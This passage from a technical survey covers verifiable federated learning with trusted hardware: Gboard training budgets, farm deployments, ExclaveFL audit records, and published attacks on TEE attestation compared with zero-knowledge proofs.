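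A system that works for analytics may not be able to handle training. Srinivas and colleagues explain that analytics needs one or a few rounds of small messages, from up to billions of devices. Training sends large models and updates back and forth over many rounds, with hundreds or thousands of devices in each. In PAPAYA, Meta's separate system for training, phones compute updates and protected servers combine them, but Eichner and colleagues say that outsiders can't verify the processing. Daly and colleagues also mention Meta's Private Processing, a 2025 system that runs language models in protected hardware but does neither analytics nor federated training.

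### Training Gboard's models

By September 2026, Google was also using its system to train Gboard models on data that phones upload once. Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems on a Japanese model. Both systems used 3,000 rounds with 6,500 devices per round.

In the old system, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed over 38 days. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally. The rounds could take 19.5 million contributions, so each upload was used about 1.1 times on average. An attacker can no longer gain influence by making a phone available more often.

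The new system also allowed a stricter limit on each device's influence. An English model needed a zCDP privacy budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous production model. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the standard conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. If a model with a particular backdoor would arise by chance in 0.001% of training runs, one device could raise that to at most about 4% under the old budget and 0.1% under the new one.

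Training took three weeks instead of two months, and a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group found no meaningful difference in typing speed. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues say much larger models may need protected graphics processors and faster communication between machines.

### Protected aggregation on farms

Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026), in *Private Computation Space*, used protected hardware for a much smaller group. In a six-month deployment, three research sites in New York trained a model to pick out, in pictures of plants, the leaves that reveal nitrogen shortages. In a ten-month deployment, ten participants in California used weather data to predict water loss from soil and crops. Participants trained on Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, and a protected server in a public cloud combined their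 updates.

The protection added less than 2% to the time per round. In the weather project, a typical round took 14.49 seconds with it and 14.40 without. The overhead was small partly because the Raspberry Pis did the training, which was the slow part, outside the protected hardware.

Participants compared the server's measurement with a fixed reference value, so the operator couldn't change the program without updating every participant at the same time. Lei and colleagues suggest using a verifiable log to avoid this.

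The noise added for differential privacy was a bigger problem than the hardware. For the plant model, it lowered the score for finding leaves from 0.85 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The best site scored 0.72 when it trained alone, so with privacy protection it gained nothing from joining.

Lei and colleagues assumed that participants wouldn't spoil a model they use themselves, so they didn't defend against poisoning. That assumption rules out pure sabotage, but a selfish participant can still improve the model for its own data at the others' expense.

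### Checking every step without keeping secrets

An ordinary quote describes a program when it starts, but training may continue for hundreds of rounds. The quote also often certifies a communication key kept in protected memory. A dishonest participant who extracts that key can send any update and still appear to be running the approved program.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems with what it calls an exclave, a protected environment that guarantees integrity but keeps no secrets in its memory. The machine's owner can read everything inside but can't change it. The only secret, the key that signs quotes, stays in a separate security processor on the chip.

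After each task, the exclave produces a signed record with hashes of the input, the code and the output. An auditor links the records by matching these hashes. Suppose A's training record has the output hash 51, B's has 62 and C's has 70. The server's aggregation record should list 51, 62 and 70 as inputs. If the server alters A's update, the record will list a different hash instead of 51. If the server leaves out B's update, nothing will connect B's record to the new model.

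The records also cover the participants' work. A hospital that multiplied its update by 10 would have to change either the approved code or its output, and the auditor could detect either change. ExclaveFL therefore makes model replacement detectable, and it slows training by less than 12%. Guo and colleagues say that general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs increase computation by orders of magnitude.

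The full design needs changes to AMD's proprietary firmware, so the tests used a variant with slightly weaker security. The system detects cheating only after it happens, and every participant that trains a model needs suitable hardware. Unlike Google's system, it doesn't hide updates from the server's operator.

### A genuine program can still have a weak rule

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that its aggregation rule resists poisoning. A server that runs plain averaging without a norm bound can produce a valid attestation quote, and one participant can still move the model to any point. Participants can at least see this in the source code before they join.

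Protected hardware can enforce a good rule more reliably. When all training runs on Google's protected servers, for example, a compromised phone can no longer skip the norm bound. But neither Google's system nor ExclaveFL shows that the training data were genuine.

The operator also controls which uploads reach the protected program. An access policy limits how the program may use an upload but doesn't guarantee that the program will use it. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their key service doesn't stop an operator from adding fake uploads. Differential privacy would still protect genuine users' data, but enough fake uploads could steer a model.

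### Attacks on the hardware

Participants have to trust the chip maker to design the hardware correctly and protect its keys. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the service provider don't collude. Participants also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine, often the operator they are trying to check.

In 2025, researchers disclosed WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three physical attacks that use a device installed between a server's memory and its processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness in how the processor encrypts memory. The same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value. If a location holds 5, then 8, then 5 again, an observer sees the first encrypted value return and can gradually work out what the values mean.

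The TEE.fail attack works on servers with DDR5, the newer type of memory, and its developers built the equipment for under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a quote for the approved program while running a different one. Eichner and colleagues left physical attacks out of scope partly because they considered them extremely sophisticated, and TEE.fail weakens that argument.

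The manufacturers don't regard such attacks as failures of their products. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic, because the processor's encryption engine would have to change.

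The risk of a physical attack depends on who owns the machine. Google runs its own data centres, so it could physically attack its own servers, although several employees would probably have to cooperate. A hospital that rents a protected server from a cloud company normally has no physical access to it. In ExclaveFL, a hospital trains on its own machine and could open it up. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody physically extracts keys from the security processor.

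In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software, without physical access, to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan was the first generation with the protection that Google's system and the ExclaveFL prototype use. Someone who fully controls a Milan server can forge quotes for any firmware version, so participants can't rely on a quote that reports updated firmware. The attack also defeats ExclaveFL's main precaution on these chips, because the stolen secret comes from the security processor that is supposed to protect the signing key.

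AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that it had already disclosed. Participants who want to verify the server's work have more reason for concern than AMD, because an operator can still use the flaw to fake the evidence. The finding applies to Milan and doesn't show that later generations have the same weakness, but Lei and colleagues list three other software-only attacks on AMD's protection, all from 2026.

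Operators may also learn secrets from a program's timing, message sizes or memory access patterns. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet protect against this, and *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) is about adding such protection. These leaks mainly threaten privacy, and they affect the correctness of the result only if they reveal a key or let someone impersonate the program.

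### Hardware compared with cryptographic proofs

Attested hardware is faster and more flexible than zero-knowledge proofs but requires trust in more parties.

| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | under 2% of round time on farms; under 12% of training speed in ExclaveFL | up to 30 minutes per round for a filter and 55 for a large sum |
| Model size | 10 million parameters in production | 23.5 million for a plain sum; an estimated 1 million for a filter |
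| Aggregation rules | any program | mostly sums and simple filters |
| Main parties to trust | the chip maker and anyone with physical access | the designers of the proof system and, in some systems, whoever ran its setup |

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the farm's covers only aggregation while ExclaveFL's also covers training. The difference is still large enough to matter in practice. A server can run a median or Krum in protected hardware almost as easily as an average, but proving that it ran either one correctly takes far more work than proving the same for an average.

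Proofs protect participants better than attestation does when they distrust the operator and the operator owns the hardware. Someone who steals an attestation key can fake the result of any program, using a forged quote that is indistinguishable from a genuine one. A proof system avoids this weakness if it is sound and its setup was honest, because stealing the server's secrets doesn't help anyone prove a false sum. Eichner and colleagues hope to combine protected hardware with secure multi-party computation, which would split the work so that breaking the hardware alone wouldn't expose the data.
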